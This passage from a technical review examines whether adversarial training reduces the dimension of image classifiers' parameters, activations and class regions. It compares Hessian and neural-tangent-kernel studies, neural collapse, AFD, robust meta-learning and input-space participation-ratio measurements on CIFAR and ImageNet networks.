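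The choice of loss raises another problem. Maddox and colleagues computed the Hessian from the training loss, while Khachaturov and Mullins used the test loss. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss, but a trained network is not usually at a minimum of its test loss, and adversarial training is not designed to minimize the clean training loss. Some eigenvalues may therefore be negative, and the formula then no longer works as a count, since with z = 1 an eigenvalue of −0.9 contributes −9 to the total.

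The loss on clean images can also be completely flat along weights that matter only under attack, such as a weight that multiplies a feature that is zero in every clean image but not in attacked ones. A better test would compute the count on both clean and attacked images, for several values of z, along with a measure that ignores scale, such as the effective rank. It would also compare networks trained with and without attacked images, with no AWP in either group.

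### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that gives each pair of inputs a similarity score. The neural tangent kernel compares how the network's output on two images responds to changes in the weights:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here f(x) is one of the network's outputs, and its gradient has one entry for every weight. A small training step on image x′ changes the output for x by an amount proportional to Θ(x, x′). For n images, the values of Θ form an n × n matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs across the images. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the error along a pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

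In theory, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed throughout training, but a real network's kernel changes with its weights, so researchers recompute it during training.

The kernel is closely related to the Hessian. If the rows of a matrix J are the gradients for the n images, the kernel matrix is JJᵀ. For squared error and a network that fits its data exactly, the Hessian is JᵀJ up to a constant factor. JJᵀ and JᵀJ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The match is only approximate for the losses that image classifiers normally use. Still, if adversarial training reduces the number of steep directions, it is sensible to look for the change in the kernel's eigenvalues.

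### Three studies of the kernel under adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Under adversarial training, the 20 largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel made up a larger share of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. This supports the claim, at least by a measure that gives most weight to the leading directions. The kernel's norm also grew to be orders of magnitude larger under standard training. If the Hessian behaves similarly, this difference in scale would lower N_eff under adversarial training even if the eigenvalues' relative sizes stayed the same.

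They interpret the first result as a sign that adversarial training makes the network depend more on robust features. In the kernels of infinitely wide networks, they had found that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues tended to remain useful under attack, while many of the others predicted the label on clean images but failed when attacked. However, keeping only the robust patterns did not give a classifier that was both accurate and robust. The leading patterns also changed substantially during adversarial training, so the network was not simply putting more weight on the patterns it started with.

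In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues found the opposite with a different measure: the kernel's effective rank was higher under adversarial training than under standard training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, mainly with a budget of 4/255. They computed the kernel on 500 training images and averaged it over the output classes.

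Both findings can be true of the same network. Suppose that, for 256 images, the standard kernel has one eigenvalue of 100, a hundred of 10 and the rest zero, while the adversarial kernel has twenty eigenvalues of 30 and 236 of 3. The top 20 eigenvalues account for 60 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues in the standard kernel and 89 per cent in the adversarial one, which suggests a lower dimension. But the effective rank rises from 89 to 152, because it gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues.

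The studies also differed in their networks, their main budgets and the images they used. Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel on each network's current training batch, so they measured the standard network on clean images and the adversarially trained one on attacked images.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, argued that Loo and colleagues found a higher effective rank in robust networks because training stopped too early. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at 8/255, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold after epochs 100 and 150, and computed kernels on clean and attacked images. The kernel changed quickly in the first 10 epochs, barely changed until epoch 100, and changed again once the learning rate fell. Before epoch 100, the effective rank was higher for robust networks, matching the earlier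 finding. Afterwards, it was similar for PGD training, single-step adversarial training and standard training.

Effective rank is hard to treat as a cause of robustness, or even as a sign of it. Networks trained with single-step attacks were not robust to PGD, yet their effective rank was similar to that of PGD-trained networks. Networks trained with TE, a variant of adversarial training that does produce robustness, had a lower effective rank than those trained with the other three methods. Li and colleagues concluded that the effective rank of the kernel does not reflect robustness.

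They also trained networks on clean images for 100 epochs, then with PGD for another 100. These networks performed about as well as those trained with PGD throughout, and training took 64 per cent as long. So robustness does not require the higher effective rank found in the early epochs of adversarial training.

Loo and colleagues separated robustness from the kernel's dimension even more directly. They took a network after 100 epochs of standard training, froze its kernel and discarded its existing predictions. They then trained a new classifier using only the frozen gradients as features. The original network had no robust accuracy. When the new classifier was trained on clean images, its robust accuracy was about 41 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, though this varied widely over three runs. When it was trained on attacked images, its robust accuracy was about 76 per cent. Both versions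 used the same kernel, so the effective rank was also the same.

These robust accuracies may be too high, because Loo and colleagues used a PGD attack designed for ordinary networks, which may be weaker against this kind of classifier. But if even part of the gap is real, two classifiers can differ greatly in robustness even when their kernels have the same dimension.

### Parameter counts do not measure representations

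The covariance matrix of a layer's activations depends only on that layer's outputs, while the Hessian and the neural tangent kernel depend on how the loss or the network's output responds to every weight in the network, including weights after the layer of interest. The Hessian and the kernel are also distinct from the rank of the network's weight matrices.

The two-path network from the first section shows that the parameter counts can change while a representation stays the same. The two values just before the final addition, taken as the representation, are x₁ and x₂ in both versions, so the activations always vary equally along two directions. But the two non-zero curvatures are 100.01 and 2 in version A and both 2 in version B, so N_eff falls from 1.08 to 0.33 at z = 10. The kernel's non-zero eigenvalues, divided by the number of inputs, equal these curvatures, so its effective rank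 rises from 1.1 to 2.

Trained networks with a flatter loss may still tend to have more compressed activations, but showing this requires measuring both in the same networks. Khachaturov and Mullins conclude that adversarial training simplifies a network's internal structure, but their evidence concerns only its parameters.

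## Checking the claim on activations: what the layers encode

Taken literally, the claim that adversarial training reduces the dimension of learned representations is about activations. This version is the easiest to check, because anyone with two trained networks and a set of images can compute the covariance matrices of the activations. Published results differ on whether the dimension rises or falls. A 2025 comparison found a twelvefold rise, while the two studies here that report a fall used either a different training method or a different learning problem.

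### The twelvefold rise

*The Easy Path to Robustness* mainly studies which training images to keep. It scores each image by how steeply the loss changes with the input, averaged over training, and finds that networks trained only on the low-scoring, "easy" images are often more robust than networks trained on equally many images chosen in other ways. Its measurement of dimension supports a secondary argument about how adversarial training changes a network's features.

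The study first maps the penultimate-layer activations for CIFAR-10 in two dimensions. Under standard training, the easy images of each class cluster tightly around the class's centre. Under TRADES with a budget of 8/255, the clusters are much harder to tell apart, which suggests that the activations do not compress well into a few dimensions. As further evidence, the study reports the κ values quoted earlier, which are 12 for the standard ResNet-18 and 143 for the TRADES network, out of a possible 512.

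*The Easy Path to Robustness* interprets this as a sign that adversarially trained networks use more of their parameter space. But the count describes activations, and parameter counts can move in the opposite direction, as they did in the two-path network of the first section. The paper also reports only one value per network, with no repeated runs, and does not specify whether the images came from the training or test set. This matters because 12 is close to the dimension expected for the training images of any ten-class network trained for long enough.

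### Why a standard network ends up with about nine dimensions

The expectation comes from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If training continues well after the network labels every training image correctly, the final-layer features settle into a very regular arrangement. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, set out its four parts:

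1. The features of every training image converge to the mean of the image's class.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes is −1/9, or an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means.
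4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The first two parts determine the dimension. As in spectrum A, the ten class means span nine dimensions around their common centre, and because they are evenly spread, they have the same variance in each. If every class mean lies at distance r from the centre, the total variance is r² and each of the nine eigenvalues is r²/9. Under complete collapse, the participation ratio, the effective rank and κ therefore all equal 9, although they disagree elsewhere. κ is 9 because eight components hold only 89 per cent of the variance.

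A κ of 12 is therefore about what we should expect from a standard network whose collapse is nearly complete, with a little spread left within the classes. It can hardly fall further, and any treatment that interrupts the collapse will appear to increase the dimension.

κ is also extremely sensitive near this point. Suppose the nine directions between classes share their variance equally, and the spread within classes is even over the other 503 directions. These invented spectra then reproduce the two published values:

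| Share of variance within classes | κ | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.02% | 12 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 6.81% | 143 | 10.4 | 15.2 |

Moving less than two percentage points of the variance takes κ from 12 to 143, while the participation ratio hardly changes. κ rises so much because, as in the earlier worked example, very small eigenvalues have to make up whatever the nine leading components lack. In real networks the small eigenvalues decline rather than staying level, so the shift would generally have to be larger. But the published pair of numbers is compatible with anything from a slight thickening of the cloud to a real spread of the features over many directions. The participation ratios of the same two networks would help distinguish these possibilities.

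### PGD training collapses and TRADES does not

The rise to 143 might hold for adversarial training as a whole if robust training in general prevented neural collapse. Su and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained two common convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a VGG, with standard training, PGD training and TRADES. The main budget on the two CIFAR sets was 8/255. They trained for 400 epochs, because collapse appears only after the training error reaches zero, and repeated each run three times.

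As the PGD-trained networks' loss on attacked training images approached zero, their features collapsed to the class means, and the means approached the regular arrangement. This happened for both clean and attacked training images, and the two sets of class means coincided. The features of attacked images were more loosely clustered around the means than those of clean images.

Under TRADES, both terms of the loss also went to zero, so the networks had fitted their training data, but the collapse measures stayed roughly ten times higher than under PGD training and the class means never approached the regular arrangement. The result was the same on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require neural collapse. The κ of 143 may therefore be a property of TRADES rather than of adversarial training in general. A ResNet-18 trained with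 PGD for long enough might well have a κ near 12, like the standard network.

However, this is a prediction rather than a measurement, because the collapse measure does not count directions. The quantity that Su and colleagues plot for the spread within classes is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\big)$$

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means themselves, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. For ten classes, this takes each of the nine directions in which the class means differ, divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, and adds up the nine results. The pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the class means do not differ. In the invented example above, all the spread within classes lies in such directions, so the measure would be zero for both networks, although one has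 a κ of 12 and the other 143. Someone would have to compute κ and the participation ratio on networks from both training methods to settle the matter.

Training length also complicates the comparison. Both kinds of robust network overfitted badly, with accuracy below 40 per cent on attacked test images. Stopping PGD training early to avoid this would leave the network only partly collapsed, probably with a higher κ than a fully trained standard network. That gap would reflect how long each network had trained past zero error, so a fair comparison would match the networks on this as well as on architecture.

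Earlier work had shown that, under standard training, collapse on training images does not carry over to test images. Su and colleagues confirmed this and found that robust networks are even further from collapse on test images. The nine-dimensional baseline should therefore hold less closely, or not at all, on test images, and a difference between training methods could shrink, grow or reverse.

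In a standard network, attacking the images destroys the collapse when the features are grouped by true label, while random noise of the same size barely affects it. The attacked features move close to another class's mean, usually at a small angle to it, rather than scattering at random. The covariance matrix of the pooled features does not depend on the labels, so the dimension may change far less than the collapse measures do. It might even fall, because the attacked images do not divide evenly among the wrong classes. If they all landed on five of the ten class means, those five would span only four dimensions.

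There is less evidence about earlier layers. Su and colleagues found that, on clean images, the spread within classes relative to the differences between classes shrinks steadily with depth, but more slowly in PGD-trained networks. If anything, this suggests that a PGD-trained network keeps more variety within each class through its middle layers, though again the measure does not count the directions in which activations vary.

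They also built simple classifiers that assign each image to the class with the nearest mean activation at a given layer. In the early layers of a standard network, such a classifier labelled about 40 per cent of attacked images correctly, even though the attacks had reduced the full network's accuracy to zero. These early features thus hold a good deal of information that survives the attack, and measuring only the penultimate layer would miss it.

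### A lower count from a different training method

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, from 2020, is sometimes the kind of result people have in mind when they link robustness to low-dimensional activations. It proposes a training method of the same name (AFD), in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the features of clean images from those of attacked ones. For each batch of images, training has three steps:

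1. Update the main network to label the clean images correctly.
2. Update the discriminator to distinguish clean features from attacked features of the same class.
3. Update the layers that produce the features so that the discriminator mistakes attacked features for clean ones.

The attacked images influence the network only through the contest with the discriminator, not through the classification loss. The study tested the hypothesis that features insensitive to attack need fewer dimensions. It counted the components that hold 99 per cent of the variance in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, over the whole test set. This layer has 512 units for the two CIFAR sets and 64 for MNIST.

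The table gives these counts, each followed by the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. AFD has two accuracies because the study includes two versions of it, trained with different discriminator losses, and does not specify which one was used for the counts.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 (0%) | 376 (0.02%) | 9 (0%) |
| PGD | 75 (36.1%) | 440 (18.3%) | 9 (90.0%) |
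| TRADES | 70 (43.5%) | 339 (21.1%) | 14 (88.7%) |
| AFD | 12 (34.5% or 37.3%) | 304 (16.3% or 18.0%) | 9 (88.8% or 90.1%) |

Ordinary adversarial training did not lower the count on any of the three data sets. The count rose by 7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 17 per cent on CIFAR-100. TRADES left the count unchanged on CIFAR-10, lowered it by 10 per cent on CIFAR-100 and raised it from 9 to 14 on MNIST. Differences of this size could easily come from random initialization, and the study reports no error bars. The only large drop was with AFD on CIFAR-10, where the count fell from 70 to 12.

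Dimension and robustness are only loosely connected in these figures. On CIFAR-10, the standard and TRADES networks have the same count, but under AutoAttack the standard network falls to zero accuracy while TRADES keeps 43.5 per cent. The PGD and AFD networks have similar accuracy with counts of 75 and 12. TRADES is the most robust under AutoAttack on both CIFAR sets, but it does not have the lowest count on either. AFD looks much stronger against plain PGD on CIFAR-10, where its better version scores 59.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 for TRADES and 40.1 for PGD training. A comparison based on that attack alone would have overstated the benefit of low dimension.

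Only 389 of the AFD network's 512 units responded to any CIFAR-10 test image, whereas every unit responded in the other three networks. The silent units alone cannot explain the fall in dimension, since 389 active units could still vary in 389 directions. The active units must also vary together, because 99 per cent of the variance lies in 12 directions. This makes AFD's features for test images look much like the collapsed features that other networks show only for training images. The normalisation layer that AFD adds after the features still needs to be ruled out as a cause, since it could alter the spectrum on its own if the comparison networks lack it.

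The size of the reduction is uncertain because the study's figures conflict. Its main text gives 6, 9 and 76 components for AFD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its table gives 9, 12 and 304. The difference is minor for CIFAR-10, though for CIFAR-100 the reduction from the standard network is 80 per cent using the text's figure and 19 per cent using the table's.

The 2025 result conflicts with the earlier study in another way. The TRADES network in *The Easy Path to Robustness* needs 143 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, so it needs at least that many to reach 99 per cent. The one in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* reaches 99 per cent with 70. Both are ResNet-18 networks with about the same perturbation budget. The use of training images in one study and test images in the other is unlikely to explain the gap, because the lower number comes from test images, whose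 features should be less collapsed. The cause is more likely a difference in training or in how the two studies prepared the activations. The two TRADES networks differ by a factor of at least two, which is more than the effect of PGD training or TRADES on any data set in the earlier study.

### The clearest fall, in few-shot learning

*Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Duan, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports a large, consistent fall in effective dimension. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) prepares a network to learn new classes from very few examples. Each training task draws a few classes, with a fixed number of labelled images per class, known as shots. MAML fine-tunes a copy of the network on those images, measures the copy's loss on other images of the same classes, and adjusts the original network so that the next fine-tuned copy will do better.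 The robust version adds a loss on attacked images to the loss measured after fine-tuning.

Duan and colleagues trained on 64 of the 100 classes in miniImageNet, each of which has 600 small photographs. They counted the components needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance in the features of clean images. With one training shot, the count was 80 for plain MAML and 22 for the robust version. With seven shots, the counts were 179 and 89. At every number of shots from one to seven, the robust version's count was lower, by between about 46 and 73 per cent. The researchers also report that other estimates of dimension showed the same trend.

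They think that the adversarial loss disturbs the learning of clean features and that the fall in dimension limits what the features can express. This would explain why robust MAML is less accurate on clean images. They therefore tried to restore the lost dimensions by training with more examples per class (shots) than the network would have at test time. The following results are for a four-layer convolutional network that had to distinguish five new classes from one example each. The test attack used ten PGD steps and a budget of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

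| Training shots | Components to 90% of variance, robust MAML | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 37.2% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 41 | 41.7% | 28.1% |
| 6 | 86 | 43.8% | 26.7% |

The count roughly quadrupled while robust accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Duan and colleagues do not name the network or the layer behind their counts, so matching the counts with these accuracies is an assumption. But a larger network, a ResNet-12, showed the same pattern: clean accuracy rose from 50.7 to 53.0 per cent, and robust accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 31 per cent.

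If low dimension made these networks robust, restoring most of the lost dimensions should have reduced their robustness more than it did. The number of dimensions instead rose with clean accuracy, but that link does not always hold. With more training shots, plain MAML's count also rose, from 80 to 179, while its clean accuracy on one-shot tasks fell. Changing the number of shots alters more than the dimension, so the experiment cannot isolate the dimension's effect.

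Duan and colleagues also counted components for the adversarial noise rather than the images. The noise needed only 4 components with one training shot and 10 with seven. They suggest this is why robustness barely depends on the number of shots.

MAML networks probably differ from ordinary classifiers here because their features start with more dimensions. A MAML network is trained on a few new classes in every task, and its features must also suit classes it has never seen. It has no fixed set of ten class means to collapse onto, so plain MAML starts at 80 dimensions or more, which leaves plenty of room for the count to fall. These networks also trained for only 12 epochs, and adding an adversarial loss to such short training could leave the features less developed, which might by itself lower the count.

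### Layer by layer in a ResNet-50

The studies above each report the dimension of a single set of features. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) followed activations through a whole network in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. They compared a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same architecture adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and networks with a noisy first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex.

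Their method comes from statistical physics and measures dimension differently from a principal component count. A manifold, in their usage, is the cloud of activations for one category. The method considers many such clouds, gives each cloud a random label of plus or minus, and asks how easily a flat boundary can separate the pluses from the minuses. For each random direction t, it finds an anchor point s̃, a representative point of the cloud that determines where the boundary can go. If ŝ is the unit vector in the direction of the anchor point, the manifold dimension, radius and width are

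$$D_M = \big\langle (t\cdot\hat s)^2 \big\rangle, \qquad R_M = \sqrt{\big\langle \lVert\tilde s\rVert^2 \big\rangle}, \qquad \text{width} = R_M\sqrt{D_M}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over random directions whose coordinates are independent normal values with variance 1. Two simple shapes show why D_M is a dimension. In a round ball, the anchor point lies along the line of t, so the squared projection is the squared length of t, which averages D for a ball of D dimensions. In a straight line segment, ŝ can point only one way or the other, and the squared projection averages 1. Because anchor points tend to lie at the edge of the cloud, D_M depends on the images that are hardest to separate, whereas κ depends on how the variance is shared over all images. The two can therefore rank networks differently.

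Dapello and colleagues measured two kinds of clouds of activations. Each class cloud came from 50 images of one ImageNet class, and there were 50 classes. Stronger attacks made these clouds wider in the penultimate layer of every network, most in the standard one and least in the adversarially trained one. Each image cloud came from 50 perturbed versions of a single image, and there were 100 images. The perturbations came from a one-step attack with random starting points and a budget of 8/255. The image clouds grew wider through the layers of the standard network but stayed roughly the same width in the adversarially trained one.

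They also plotted the manifold dimension (D_M) of the class clouds and the number of components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance at each layer, but they based their argument about robustness on width and on how many clouds a boundary can separate. Width can't substitute for dimension, because D_M can rise or fall while width stays the same. For example, a cloud with twice the radius and a quarter of the dimension has the same width.

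The result suggests how adversarial training could work without changing the dimension. If small changes to an image produce only small changes in its activations, the network is harder to fool, however many directions the activations change in. Measures of dimension that ignore scale would miss this, so researchers should report the total variance of the activations for the perturbed versions of each image as well as for the pooled images.

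The pattern held for ResNet-50 networks trained with a larger budget and a different limit on the perturbation. Dapello and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise a spoken word in a two-second clip. The adversarially trained network became insensitive to attacked sounds only at the final pooling layer, so measuring a few layers earlier would have missed the effect. The geometry is not specific to adversarial training, because a network trained with random noise but tested without it had a similar geometry, although it was never trained on attacks.

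### The measurements side by side

All the networks in this table are convolutional, so the results may not extend to vision transformers or language models. Where two numbers appear, the first is for standard training, or for plain MAML in the few-shot case.

| Study | Training | Layer | Measure | Inputs | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Easy Path to Robustness* | TRADES | Penultimate | Components to 95% | CIFAR-10, set not specified | Up, 12 to 143 |
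| Su and colleagues | PGD | Penultimate | Neural collapse | Training images, clean and attacked | Collapse in both, which suggests little change |
| Su and colleagues | TRADES | Penultimate | Neural collapse | Training images, clean and attacked | No collapse, which suggests a rise |
| *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* | PGD | Penultimate | Components to 99% | Clean test images | Slightly up on CIFAR-10 (70 to 75) and CIFAR-100 (376 to 440), level on MNIST |
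| *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* | TRADES | Penultimate | Components to 99% | Clean test images | Level on CIFAR-10, down on CIFAR-100 (376 to 339), up on MNIST (9 to 14) |
| *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* | AFD | Penultimate | Components to 99% | Clean test images | Down on CIFAR-10 (70 to 12) and CIFAR-100 (376 to 304), level on MNIST |
| Duan and colleagues | Robust MAML | Not specified | Components to 90% | Clean miniImageNet images | Down, 80 to 22 with one shot and 179 to 89 with seven |
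| Dapello and colleagues | PGD | Several, from input to final pooling | Manifold width, not dimension | Perturbed versions of single ImageNet images | Stable through the layers, where the standard network's width grows |

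## Checking the claim on input space, and the explanation that class regions shrink

Dimension falls far more in input space than in parameters or activations. Salvatore and colleagues measured the class regions of 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found participation ratios of about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones. Their explanation is that a region that spreads in more directions comes closer to every image, so an attack needs only a small change to enter it. Reducing the region's dimension moves it too far away for a small change to reach.

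The trend is clear, but much of it could come from how the researchers found points in each region and from the fixed confidence threshold that defines the region. One fairly robust network in the set also has regions almost as high-dimensional as those of the standard network.

### Why dimension would affect distance

A random point in a room is usually closer to a large sheet of plywood than to a long wire. The wire can miss the point in two directions and the sheet in only one. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy model in which the class region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image x to the ellipsoid 𝓔 is

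$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The image and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, so their difference has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, and each of these adds the full 1/6. In the other d directions the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and only the part that sticks out beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

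For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues draw the semi-axes evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. These are the results for some dimensions that come up below:

| Dimension d | From missing directions | From beyond the radius | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510.3 | 0 | 510 |
| 250 | 470.3 | 0 | 470 |
| 1,397 | 279.2 | 0 | 279 |
| 3,016 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 19 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 13 |

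For comparison, an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 covers a squared distance of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. (Salvatore and colleagues put the distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid at about 50, but their formula gives about 11 with these radii.)

The toy model supports the main idea, since reducing the dimension from 3,060 to 250 increases the squared distance 36-fold. But it fits the rest of their argument less well. They attribute the best networks' remaining weakness to the gap between 250 dimensions and the 10 or so of natural images. In the toy model, closing that gap adds only 9 per cent to the squared distance. A region of 250 dimensions is already far out of an attack's reach in the toy model, yet a network with class regions of roughly this kind still fails on 29 per cent of attacked test images.

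The formula also depends on size. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with an R of 1 has an expected squared distance of 468, almost the same as a 250-dimensional one with an R of 19.3. So a network could move its class regions away from other images by shrinking the regions by the same factor in every direction, which would leave their dimension and participation ratio unchanged.

### The measurements on 18 networks

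To collect points from a class region, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the probability of the chosen class, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension from up to a million of these images per class.

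The networks, which include TRADES and AWP networks, come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, falls as robust accuracy rises, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. The participation ratios are better evidence than the nearest-neighbour estimates, because they have roughly levelled off at a million samples while the nearest-neighbour estimates are still rising. The nearest-neighbour estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. They average about 150 for the most robust networks, but one class of a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy is listed at 2,138.

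The same trend appears on ImageNet, where the threshold is 0.8 and every network has a clean accuracy of at least 70 per cent. The accuracy minimum matters because the robust networks on a leaderboard differ from a standard one in many ways besides adversarial training, including architecture, extra or synthetic training data, and clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not control for these differences.

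The natural-image baseline of about 10 needs checking because Fort and colleagues had earlier reported a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which would mean that the most robust networks already match natural images. But they also report that 98 components hold 90 per cent of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98 / 0.9², or 121, so the two figures cannot describe the same covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour baseline of about 20, from Salvatore and colleagues, is more secure because *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) gives similar estimates, between 22 and 29, for four of the ten classes.

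A network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent is the most awkward case for the hypothesis. Its class regions have participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog figure is within 2 per cent of the standard network's. If a region with that many dimensions came within reach of nearly every image, attacks could make the network label nearly every image "frog". But for 43 per cent of the test images, AutoAttack found no change within the budget that produced any wrong label, including "frog".

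This network shows that some resistance to attacks is possible without a class region losing most of its dimensions. Raising robust accuracy from 43 to 70 per cent may still require lower-dimensional regions. The networks with robust accuracies of 60 and 71 per cent have regions with far fewer dimensions for some classes, down to 289 and 80 respectively. Those lowest-dimensional regions are also the only ones where any sampled images are recognisable. A few look like dogs, horses or deer, while the samples from the 43 per cent network look like noise.

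### What the samples inherit from their starting points

Random noise images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so their true participation ratio is 3,072. A sample of a million would give a measured value of about 3,063, according to Chun and colleagues' formula for the bias from limited samples. The measured value for the standard network's class regions is about 3,060, so the sampled images are about as high-dimensional as the noise they started from.

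We should expect this if the search barely moved the starting images. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from the starting image to the class region falls towards zero as the participation ratio rises. They also found that the eigenvalues for standard networks cluster narrowly around 0.1, close to the variance of the starting noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. So the figure of 3,060 mainly describes the noise. It also shows that the network's class region passes close to almost any noise image, but the participation ratio adds little to what the distance already shows.

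The same mechanism can produce a low participation ratio without changing the directions involved. Suppose the search moves each noise image by a random amount along 100 fixed directions, with mean zero and equal variance along each. If the average squared distance moved is 3, the final images have a participation ratio of 3,060, and if it is 300, the ratio is 318. In both cases the search uses the same 100 directions, and the final images vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

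Robust networks resist small changes, so the search does have to travel farther, with squared distances of up to about 600. A longer distance can lower the participation ratio by itself. The two predictions that Salvatore and colleagues test, that robust networks have lower-dimensional regions and that lower-dimensional regions are farther away, are therefore not independent. The example cannot fully explain the result, because the real spectra for robust networks also show compression in some directions, which added variance alone would not cause. It is unknown how much of the drop from 3,060 to 250 comes from compression and how much from distance.

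The search procedure also differed between networks. For robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues often had to add noise or momentum before the search would succeed, and for two combinations of network and class it never did. Added noise would tend to raise the participation ratio, so it probably did not create the trend, but momentum could have raised or lowered the ratio. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes in general between where a network's failures lie and which of them a given search can reach.

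Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They defined the region as all images whose similarity to a given text is at least 0.6. For full-size images, they measured participation ratios above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Random letters describe no concept, so the measurement seems to reflect how easily the search can raise a score from any starting point more than how the network represents a particular concept.

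The estimate would be better if the sampler kept moving within the region after reaching it, until its position no longer depended on the starting image. This would be slow in 3,072 dimensions, and the sampler might never leave the part of the region it first entered. But even a partial run would show whether the participation ratio drifts from its initial value.

### A fixed threshold cuts robust networks differently

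Adversarially trained networks are less confident than standard ones. On CIFAR-10 test images that the networks label correctly, Salvatore and colleagues report confidence of 60 to 70 per cent for robust networks and often 95 per cent or more for standard ones. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes typical photographs of cats in the standard network's cat region but excludes them from the robust network's. The comparison is uneven because the robust network's region is limited to images that it classifies as cats more confidently than it classifies real cats, while the standard network's region includes images that it classifies about as confidently as real cats.

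The size of the mismatch can be worked out from the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose the nine wrong classes have equal scores and the right class leads them by g. Its probability is then

$$p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + 9}$$

A standard network with 95 per cent confidence has a lead of 5.14, and a robust network with 65 per cent confidence has a lead of 2.82. The threshold of 0.9 requires a lead of 4.39, which is 85 per cent of the typical lead in the standard network and 156 per cent in the robust one. The threshold would have to be about 0.55 to require 85 per cent of the typical lead in the robust network.

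The rescaling in the first section illustrates the same point. Multiplying the robust network's scores by 1.83 would raise its typical confidence to 95 per cent without changing its true robust accuracy, but the region where its confidence exceeds 0.9 would expand to include everything previously above 0.55. The search would then reach that region sooner, so the samples would probably keep more of their starting noise and have a higher participation ratio.

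Salvatore and colleagues present the high threshold as a strength because it limits the measurement to images that the network confidently accepts. That is reasonable for comparing networks with people, since a standard network accepts noise as a cat even under a strict threshold, but it is a problem for comparing networks with each other. Repeating the measurement at thresholds matched to each network's own confidence would show how much of the trend depends on the threshold. The paper dates from March 2026, and no independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October, so this remains an open question.

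### An earlier study found the opposite trend

In 2022, Fort and colleagues reported that better and more robust networks have higher-dimensional class regions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper does not cite the earlier one or discuss the difference.

Their method uses the random slices introduced in the first section:

1. Take a training image from some other class, and choose d random perpendicular directions.
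2. Change the image along those directions only, using gradient steps to raise the probability of the target class.
3. Record the highest probability reached, and repeat ten times for each value of d.
4. Fit a curve and find the d at which the probability crosses 50 per cent.
5. Subtract that d from 3,072 to get the dimension of the region.

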